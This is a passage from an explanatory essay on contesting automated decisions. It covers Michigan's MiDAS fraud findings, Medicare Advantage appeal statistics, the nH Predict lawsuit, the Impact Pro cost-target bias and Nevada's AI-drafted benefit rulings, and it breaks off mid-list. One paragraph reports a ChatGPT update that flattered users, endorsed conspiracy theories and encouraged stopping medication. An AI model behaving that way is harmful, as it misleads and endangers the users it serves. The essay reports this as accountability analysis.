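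### Would a better machine protect more people?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four reasons for preferring a human decision: humans might be more accurate, people should take part in decisions about themselves and hear reasons, machines might fail to reason or to treat people as individuals, and automation might harm society more widely. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He adds that human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, because people are involved in both and the main difference is when they are involved.

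One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where a machine-learning tool was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city replaced it with human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often. Flint replaced the whole system and did not review individual complaints, so the case shows only that a human decision can be worse than a machine's.

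Review can also introduce errors. Let *a* be the share of reviewed decisions that were right to begin with, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of right decisions that he spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *d*

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overturns one in ten of its correct decisions. If the reviewer checks every decision, accuracy changes by 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.04, from 90% to 86%.

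Research on bail gives this worry some support. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, while the other 10% did better.

A right to contest differs from a rule that humans must review every decision, though, because people choose which decisions to contest. If they contest wrong decisions more often, so that only half of the contested decisions were right, the same reviewer improves accuracy in those cases by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. People who contest may also bring information that the system did not have. Angelova and her colleagues found some evidence that the judges who beat the algorithm used such information. This argument works well when the system's inputs are wrong, but it is much weaker when people cannot tell that a decision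 is wrong, because the contested decisions are then no more likely to contain errors than the rest.

Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens:

P(outcome | score = *s*) = *s*

If a company estimates that 1,000 people each have a 20% risk of missing a payment, about 200 of them should miss one. A company required to recalibrate a faulty score would have to do so for everyone, including people who never complained.

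But a calibrated score can still fail to distinguish between customers. If 10% of all customers miss a payment, a company can give everybody a 10% risk and be perfectly calibrated. A score can also be calibrated for the wrong outcome. SafeRent's score might have predicted missed store-card payments perfectly and still have misjudged how often voucher holders paid their rent. The right would protect people from a misaligned score only if it also required the company to test the score against the outcome its customers care about.

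Even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes about individuals. Huq himself discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one official investigated. A few such errors would hardly affect the system's overall figures, so someone had to look at Taylor's case to find the mistake.

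A customer would need the scores and payment records of many other people to enforce Huq's right against a miscalibrated score. European data protection authorities can already demand those records when they need them for an investigation.

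## How often people appeal, and how often they win

There are few statistics on the European right to contest, but plenty on two American programmes. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed tens of thousands of its own fraud findings, and the results show how many were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, a form of private health insurance mainly for older Americans, insurers must report how many refusals patients appeal and how many of those they reverse. Together, these figures allow a rough estimate of the share of a system's errors that appeals correct.

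### Michigan's thirteen-week average

In October 2013, Michigan began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. To look for one kind of fraud, claiming benefits for weeks of paid work, the agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her average is:

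(5 × $1,300) ÷ 13 = $500 a week

She now seems to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks for which she reported no wages. Her employer's figure and the arithmetic are both right, but the state wanted to know whether she had worked in a particular week, and an average cannot show that. So although the rule was simple enough to explain in a sentence, it was misaligned.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the practice had led to 72% of the findings that the agency had by then overturned in its ongoing review. MiDAS probably also failed to import records properly, as state documents described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest.

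The woman in the example could have refuted the accusation with her payslips, but only if she learned of it in time. According to claimants who sued in federal court, MiDAS often sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to an online account that people had little reason to check once their benefits had ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud, and they then had thirty days to appeal. The state's auditor general concluded in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time (OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the auditor also told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people. Some innocent people faced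 fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

Those who did appeal usually won. An earlier audit, in February 2016, found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed.

### What the reviews found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Working with the Department of Labor, the agency first reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from this review.

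The rate was lower in a second batch of 28,000 cases. By May 2017, the agency had examined 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. If the two batches did not overlap, it had overturned 27,837 findings out of 36,881, or about 75%. Some of the reversals in the second batch do not prove that the person was innocent. The agency dropped any case that rested on the quarterly average unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers did not cooperate. Dropping these cases was right, since the agency lacked adequate evidence for the accusation.

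People who appealed were cleared about 92% of the time, and the agency's own review of the first batch cleared 93%. If innocent people had mostly appealed and guilty people mostly had not, the review should have found far more real fraud than the appeals did. The close match suggests that claimants who never appealed were about as likely to be innocent as those who did. The second batch weakens this conclusion, although the review overturned almost half of the findings in that batch too.

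### Who stopped the automatic findings

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015. It had been losing most appeals, which should have warned it that something was badly wrong. An agency that tracked challenges to its decisions, as Landau and colleagues recommend, could have seen this early. But each appeal dealt with one person's benefits, and a successful appeal did not oblige the agency to re-examine the next accusation.

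The agency also had a financial reason not to look too closely. A press report copied in the AI Incident Database describes a state fund that consisted mostly of fines from fraud claims. The fund grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state's budget.

Claimants and a union filed a federal lawsuit in the spring of 2015. That August, Michigan Public (2015) interviewed Steve Gray, a law professor whose organization helped unemployed workers, about what had happened when MiDAS replaced human adjudicators. The auditor general was also preparing a critical report, and according to the press account, the agency began requiring employees to check fraud findings as publication approached. No court appears to have ruled against the system by then, so the timing suggests that outside pressure led to the change, though the records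 do not show which critic persuaded the agency. Individual appeals probably helped indirectly, because organizations like Gray's saw many of them.

Pressure also led the agency to review more cases. After the first review, Congressman Sander Levin demanded that the state check every case the system had decided automatically (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)), and the agency agreed to examine the rest. In August 2017 it announced that it had finished and was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)). The wider review was system correction because it reached people who had missed every deadline.

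A class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, later won the victims a $20 million settlement, long after the automatic findings had ended. They had waited nearly nine years for it, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Four million refusals

Medicare Advantage plans are a private alternative to Medicare, the government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. They covered 33 million people in 2024. Almost all the plans require prior authorization for some kinds of care, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it.

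*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organization KFF, uses figures that insurers submit to the government. It reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024 in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least partly. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other refusals, about 3.6 million.

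These figures cover all refusals, whether made by a doctor, a clerk or a program, so they cannot show whether automated refusals are wrong more often than others. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require insurers to report how many requests they approve and refuse with the help of technology such as AI.

The newest data, for 2025, are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients appealed. The drop from 80.7% may partly reflect a change in measurement, because the new figures leave out urgent requests and, under federal guidance, should now combine every level of appeal. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so there is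 no new figure for the share of refusals that people contest.

The reversal rate also depends on who reviews the case. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Insurers on the federal marketplace, which has no such automatic review, reversed only 43% of appealed refusals in 2025. The health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers consider appeals more carefully because an outsider may check their decisions. If so, automatic outside review helps people who appeal but doesn't make anyone more likely to appeal.

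### What share of the errors do appeals correct?

A high reversal rate could mean that patients appeal only when they have a strong case, so most of the refusals they accept are correct. It could also mean that insurers are wrong most of the time and few patients appeal. The reversal rate cannot show which is true because it leaves out the refusals that nobody appealed.

Let *q* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of those that the insurer reverses, and *e* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. If every reversal marks an error, appeals correct *q* × *r* of all refusals, while (1 − *q*) × *e* of them are errors that nobody contests. Then:

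share of errors corrected = *qr* ÷ (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*e*)

With round numbers, *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.8, so appeals correct errors in 8% of all refusals. If unappealed refusals are wrong just as often as appealed ones, *e* is 0.8 and another 72% of refusals are uncorrected errors. Appeals then fix 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%, of the errors. If only one in five unappealed refusals is wrong, the share is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or 31%. The 2024 figures give slightly higher results:

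| Share of unappealed refusals that are wrong (*e*) | Errors corrected, round numbers (*q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.8) | Errors corrected, 2024 data (*q* = 0.115, *r* = 0.807) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.20 | 31% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 68% |

In the second row from the bottom, 380,000 patients get their refusals reversed and about 726,000 others accept a wrong refusal. Appeals correct most of the errors only if patients are very good at telling which refusals are wrong. When *e* equals *r*, the formula reduces to *q*, so the share of errors that appeals correct equals the share of refusals that people appeal. Michigan's first review came close to this case, although nobody appears to have published the share of its findings that people appealed.

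If the reversal rate were 67%, as in 2025, and people still appealed 11.5% of refusals, the share corrected would be about 30% with *e* at 0.2. The result changes little because the reversal rate affects it much less than the number of errors nobody appeals.

The formula assumes that every reversal marks an error, but some may not. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document, in which case the insurer's refusal was reasonable until the doctor sent it. If half of the reversals in 2024 were of this kind, appeals would correct about 21% of the errors with *e* at 0.2, instead of 34%. The formula also treats every refusal upheld on appeal as correct. So few refusals are upheld on appeal that even if one in five of those were wrong, the result would fall by less than one percentage point.

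To measure *e*, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of unappealed refusals. An insurer could arrange such a review at any time, and a regulator could order one. Patients cannot arrange one because they see only their own files.

People also appeal rarely when the government runs the programme. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for few services. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of its refusals, and only 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. Low appeal rates therefore do not prove that an insurer has tried to discourage patients from appealing. Patients may not appeal because they are ill, confused by the rules or content with another treatment.

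### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes his case and follows the class action that his estate and other patients brought in November 2023. The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with similar people in a database of about six million and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

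The patients allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is right, the company's records would be a poor test of the program, because its predictions would look accurate whenever staff followed them.

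The often-quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. According to Potter, it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are correct, the 90% covers about two refusals in every thousand, and the error rate among the other 998 could be much lower or just as high. In the formula, *q* would be 0.002 and *r* 0.9, so appeals would correct about 0.9% of errors if *e* is 0.2, and 0.2% if *e* is 0.9. The 0.2% appeal rate is far below KFF's 11.5%, and the court has not tested the complaint's figures.

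Patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue over a Medicare refusal, but none of these patients had done so. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused them because, on the facts they alleged, finishing was virtually impossible. They said that UnitedHealth promptly issued another refusal when a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages, which ended the process before a court could review it. The judge had to assume at that stage that all this was true. If it is, a high reversal rate was partly a way of keeping the system out of court, since each patient who won lost the right to challenge it.

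Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Two claims based on the insurance contract survived. UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the patients say that a program made them.

This narrow claim limited what the patients could learn about the program. In an *Order* (2026) issued by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. She also ordered the company to produce its internal AI board's reviews of the program and material from government investigations. But she let it withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the program,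 because she did not think they were relevant to the claim of a broken promise about who decides.

The patients could therefore win by proving that a program made the decisions, without anyone establishing whether its predictions were accurate. If doctors made the final decisions, the patients could lose even if the program was badly wrong.

Elkins did allow them to look beyond their own cases. UnitedHealth wanted to start with only the named patients, but she refused, so the documents must cover everyone in the proposed class. They go back to 2017, two years before the company says it started using nH Predict, so refusals before and after that point can be compared. She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusals of such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the program. An increase that large is a reason to investigate, but it does not show which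 refusals were wrong.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the patients' lawyers say they also want damages for premiums, arguing that customers paid too much for plans that promised decisions by medical staff. This would let them seek money for the whole class without reviewing every patient's medical file, but it would not show which refusals were mistakes. UnitedHealth wants to use the "filed-rate" defence, which bars customers from claiming damages on the grounds that a price filed with a regulator was too high.

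A trial is at least a year away. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, the court (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add its new defence, gave the patients' experts more time and asked both sides to propose later dates for the other steps.

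### 168 challenges and the evidence behind them

Neither Michigan nor KFF recorded what evidence people had when they appealed. Stewart, who sorted failed challenges into five kinds, also tried to measure how much difference access to evidence makes. He collected 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some access to the system's inputs, outputs, logic or patterns of results, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none.

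The organization's explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, about 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four others received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. That is too few cases to prove much, though they fit his argument for access to evidence.

Several features of the survey exaggerate the contrast between 93% and 9%. Stewart stresses that the survey cannot show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they expect to lose, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Many of the challengers were government agencies, which can demand records from a company and rarely announce an investigation that found nothing. Stewart also counts a settlement of $50,000 or more as a success, even if the defendant admitted no fault.

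He classified all the cases alone. When he reclassified fifty of them two weeks later, he reached the same answer on evidence access 47 times, which shows he was consistent but not that his judgement was sound. His totals also vary. One table gives 1 success in 11 cases without access, another gives 1 in 13, and the list at the end contains 14 such cases. He describes three of the losing cases as having access in the text but lists them as lacking it.

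At least one entry is wrong. Stewart records *People v. Wakefield* as a success with full access, although New York's highest court upheld the refusal to disclose TrueAllele's code. Reclassifying one case, or even several, would not remove the contrast, but the error shows the risk of relying on a single coder.

The unfinished cases are a bigger problem. Of the 28 challenges without evidence access, 17 were still going on. In the most extreme case, if all 17 succeeded and all 31 unfinished challenges with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That result is unlikely, but it shows how much of the gap depends on the 11 finished challenges without access.

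The one challenge that succeeded without access to evidence was in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. As in Michigan, political pressure worked without anyone having to prove a fault in the program to a judge. The six challenges that failed despite full access were lawsuits against online platforms, most of which American law shields from liability for what users post. The evidence did not help those challengers because the law gave them no claim.

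The survey is therefore most useful as a list of obstacles. It strongly supports the claim that challengers have great difficulty winning without evidence, but it does not show that 93% of them would win if they all had it.

### One large bill and many small benefits

Evidence about a program is expensive, and the person who needs it usually has little money at stake. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) explains why the usual test for how much procedure the government owes someone, from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, doesn't work here. The test weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Working out how a computer system reaches its decisions is one large cost, while the benefit builds up slowly over all the decisions that the answer would correct, so a hearing officer dealing with one person sees the whole cost and a tiny part of the benefit.

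Michigan's agency refunded about $20.8 million and overturned at least 27,800 findings, an average of no more than about $750 per finding. If an expert charged $200,000 to analyse MiDAS, no sensible claimant would pay that to recover $750, and no hearing officer would order the state to pay it. Divided among all the overturned findings, the fee would be about $7 each.

The woman with five weeks' wages would need only her payslips for her own appeal. The expert would show that the same average lay behind thousands of other accusations. He might not need the source code. If he changed the weeks she had worked but kept her total pay the same, the finding would not change, which would show that the system ignored the fact it was supposed to establish.

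In other cases a claimant may need the expert just to win her own hearing. Citron warns that hearing officers tend to assume a computer is right. She says expert testimony could counter this, but she expects the cost-benefit test to deny it to claimants because it costs so much. The faults may also be in rules that nobody knowingly adopted, since programmers often change a policy when they translate it into code, and hearings about one person at a time are poorly suited to discovering such changes.

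In a class action, the lawyers pay for one analysis on behalf of the whole group and recover the expense if they win. But they need a judge's permission to represent the group, which Michigan's victims failed to get in federal court. They also have to choose claims that the law allows, and, as in the UnitedHealth case, these can be far from the question an expert would want to answer. Class actions can be slow too. Michigan's victims waited nine years for money the state should never have taken, and a frail patient who needs rehabilitation may not live to see the result.

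Publicly funded experts could start sooner. Stewart proposes testing services that would help people facing automated decisions, roughly as public defenders help people facing criminal charges. Staff at libraries and job centres would help people submit altered versions of their applications, using standard sets of changes for each kind of decision. The service could combine many people's results and report any pattern to a regulator or a class-action lawyer. It would need public money and a legal right to run the tests. Stewart estimates that the testing systems would be cheap for companies, but bases this only on a comparison with the cost of handling credit disputes and data requests.

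Citron would go further and replace part of the adversarial process with an "inquisitorial model of quality control", in which checking the system no longer depends on a claimant's ability to challenge it. Michigan's reviews worked much like this once they began. The agency reopened the files itself, so people could get their money back without understanding the thirteen-week average or even knowing they could appeal.

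## A health score trained on the wrong target: a fault patients could not see

People accused by Michigan's unemployment agency could dispute the accusation if they heard about it in time. Patients had no such chance with Impact Pro, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum that helped American hospitals decide who should get extra care. Patients did not apply for this care and would not normally learn that they had been passed over because of a score. In October 2019, researchers reported in the journal *Science* that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The researchers discovered this from a hospital's records, not from a complaint.

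### Why cost understated need

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how one large academic hospital chose patients for its programme. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

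The score was meant to identify patients with complex health needs. Insurance records contain costs but no measure of need, so the developers trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. Its inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and bills, but not race.

Sicker people usually get more treatment, so cost seemed a sensible choice. But a patient's bills also depend on whether he gets the treatment he needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that two men have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly and has bills of $12,000 a year. The other misses his appointments because he cannot get time off work, and his bills are $8,000 a year. If the two are otherwise alike, a model that predicts costs well will give the second man a lower score, although he may need a nurse's help more.

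Black patients were more often in the second man's position. With the same number of chronic illnesses, they cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs and childcare, and to evidence of mistrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently. The model, trained on patients' bills, correctly predicted that Black patients would cost less.

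### What the hospital's records showed

The researchers had the scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They first compared the health of patients with the same scores. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

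To find the cause, they then checked the score against what the model was predicting. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. With E standing for an average, the results for cost and illness are:

E(cost | score, Black) ≈ E(cost | score, white)

E(illness | score, Black) > E(illness | score, white)

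To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could match this simulation, because it used illnesses that nobody would have known about when calculating the scores. A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of records and change only the target. The results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores were:

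| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even a hospital concerned only with cost would have had reason to choose the second model, which selects many more Black patients than the first. Programmes of this kind save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on ordinary care. A hospital would prefer the first model if it wanted only to find its most expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the maker's choice was reasonable given that saving money was one of the programme's goals.

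This is a clear case of a misaligned objective. A patient could confirm that every diagnosis and bill in his file was correct. The code ran as written. Other people with his score got the same treatment, and if he waited a year, his bills would probably match the prediction.

### Optum's reply and what came after

Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. The company said hospitals were supposed to consider many things besides cost, most importantly the doctor's expertise. The study had tested whether doctors' decisions corrected the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors therefore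 corrected very little of the bias, perhaps because each saw only a few of the patients.

The company nevertheless repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers continued to help without pay and hoped a future version would include the improvements. No public record appears to show whether hospitals ever received the improved version.

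New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019. They told the company either to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) have since repeated the original finding in other settings, working with dozens of organizations, as they describe in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. They found that models with the wrong target were far more common than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. For example, the standard method for sorting patients in American emergency departments relies partly on how many resources each patient is likely to use, which varies with race and insurance.

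*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, supports the original diagnosis with a different statistical measure. Among high-risk patients, a difference between Black and white patients appeared when models predicted cost and disappeared when they predicted chronic illness. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so a better target may not solve the whole problem. Evidence of actual harm is limited. A US government review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, found 58 relevant studies, only 17 of which examined how algorithms affected disparities.

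### Faults that nobody complains about

The gap between 4.8 and 3.8 illnesses is a difference between averages over many patients. Many white patients were sicker than many Black patients with the same score, so no comparison of two patients' files could have revealed the gap. A person who knows only his own case cannot detect a fault that consists of a difference between groups.

People also rarely complain about errors in their favour. The wrong target gave fairly healthy white patients a nurse because their bills were high and kept sicker patients out of the programme, but only the sicker patients had a reason to object.

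Others never learn that anyone made a decision. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) includes a woman's lawsuit alleging that Facebook's advertising system discriminated against women when showing life insurance advertisements. She did sue, but people normally don't know about an advertisement they weren't shown. A delay can be just as hard to notice. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that a race-based medical calculation delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants for years.

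Some harms are too small for anyone to pursue. The playbook's examples include clinics that predict which patients will miss an appointment. Their models treat all missed visits alike, whether the patient forgot or had no way of getting there. If a clinic double-books the slots of patients it expects not to come, those with poor transport will sometimes wait an extra half hour. Few would complain, and fewer would suspect a model, though the lost time could add up to thousands of hours.

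### Would pooled complaints have found it?

If one patient cannot see a pattern, perhaps a database of many patients' complaints could reveal it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for this. It checks whether a group files more reports than its share of the population would predict. The result depends on two things:

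group's share of reports ÷ group's share of population = relative risk of harm × relative rate of reporting

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative rate of reporting is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number. Multiplying the two gives the ratio of the group's share of reports to its share of patients. Suppose a group makes up 12% of patients and files 21% of the reports, a ratio of 1.75. If its members report harm at most 25% more readily than average, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. But if they suffer harm twice as often and report it half as readily, the ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the test misses their higher risk. This is a real danger in health care, where Black patients have long had less trust in the system.

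The test works well in favourable conditions. Dai and colleagues ran it on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how large an excess of reports it required. Every version did so by 20 April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The test also recovered known disparities in mortgage decisions, under several assumptions about who would report.

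But vaccinated men with myocarditis knew they were ill, manufacturers and health professionals had to file reports, and the researchers already knew which illness to look for. Mortgage applicants also know when a bank has turned them down. Patients passed over by Impact Pro could not have reported anything unless someone had first told them their scores.

Even then, counting the patients who were left out would have wrongly suggested that the programme favoured Black patients. They made up about 12% of the hospital's sample but 19% of those enrolled. Because they were sicker overall, they were more likely than white patients to get into the programme, though not as likely as their health warranted. A useful report would have to come from someone who was sick enough to deserve a place and did not get one, but patients cannot judge whether they deserved a place without knowing how ill the others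 are.

Access to comparable cases could solve this problem, but only with a lot of data. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in averages:

*n* ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The difference here is one illness. Assuming the number of illnesses per patient has a standard deviation of 3, the formula gives 16 × 9 = 144. A patient's expert would need the scores, race and later diagnoses of about 144 Black and 144 white patients with similar scores. The handful of forms that Glenn Rodríguez borrowed from other prisoners to challenge his COMPAS score would have been far too few. Privacy is another obstacle, since the researchers could not publish the hospital's records and released an artificial dataset instead.

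Telling patients what the score predicts would be much easier. Predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, but even the people who use a score may not know that this is what it does. In the playbook's worked example, the head of the team using a score can say only that it predicts "risk", and the answer turns up in the developer's promotional material. A patient or doctor who knew that the score predicted cost could at least ask whether it was fair to people who get less care, though they would still need the data to prove that it was not.

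The case for pooled complaints is stronger when everyone can see what a system produces. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned algorithms, includes Twitter's tool for cropping photographs, which users suspected of cutting out Black people. In April 2025, users complained that an update to ChatGPT flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had missed the problem before release and withdrew the update in about a week. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use this example to argue for permanent reporting systems, which they say are not yet mainstream for AI. They also note that the flattery was funny, alarming and easy to share, while a fault that affects a small group may never attract attention.

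### What audits find and miss

An audit can examine everyone's results, including those of people who have no complaint or don't know about the decision, but it can still miss that a score was trained on the wrong target. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health scores, including the one in the *Science* study, by how well they predicted cost. By that measure, a score that predicted costs perfectly would have rated highest, however badly it reflected need. An auditor who only compared predicted with actual costs for each race would also have found no problem with the program.

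To find the fault, an auditor has to decide what the score should measure and then find data on it that do not depend on the score's target. For emergency departments, Obermeyer and colleagues asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss. They looked for those conditions in patients' records and found that the existing method caught them more often in white patients than in Black patients.

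The records limit what such an audit can find. A person who never sees a doctor has no blood pressure reading and perhaps no diagnosis, so the *Science* study may have understated the gap in need. Auditors also find only the differences they look for. The study compared Black patients with white patients and could not examine people with several racial or ethnic identities. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) notes that research still concentrates on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

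Complaints work better for mistakes about individuals, such as the false answer that Rodríguez found on his form. People can also report a harm that no auditor thought to test for, as ChatGPT's users did. And they keep using a system after an audit ends, so they can notice problems when its makers change it.

Some regulators now require companies to test their own systems. In July 2024, New York's financial regulator told insurers to check that AI and outside data do not discriminate unfairly, and to look for a less biased alternative if a system affects one group disproportionately (Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*). Those instructions apply to whom insurers cover and what they charge, not to which patients get extra care.

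Much depends on the hospitals that buy care scores. Runquist writes that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect unfair results, while the federal government narrows its requirements. He wants health system leaders to demand transparency from sellers and to check for disparities before and after they start using a system. Hospitals are well placed to run these checks because they already hold the necessary scores, diagnoses and test results.

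## Nevada's AI-drafted benefit rulings and reasons that may not be the real ones

Patients passed over by Impact Pro received no reasons because nobody told them a decision had been made. People in Nevada who appeal a refusal of unemployment benefits get a hearing and a written ruling that explains the result. But a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more, may now have drafted that ruling, and a state employee may have spent only minutes checking it. A language model can write fluent reasons for a recommendation even if those reasons did not produce it.

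### From transcript to ruling

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation began working with Google in September 2023, while it was still clearing appeals from the pandemic. It decided not to train a model of its own. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the plan in September 2024 was to adapt one of Google's general models and connect it to a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeal decisions. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes much the same process:

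1. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing by video call.
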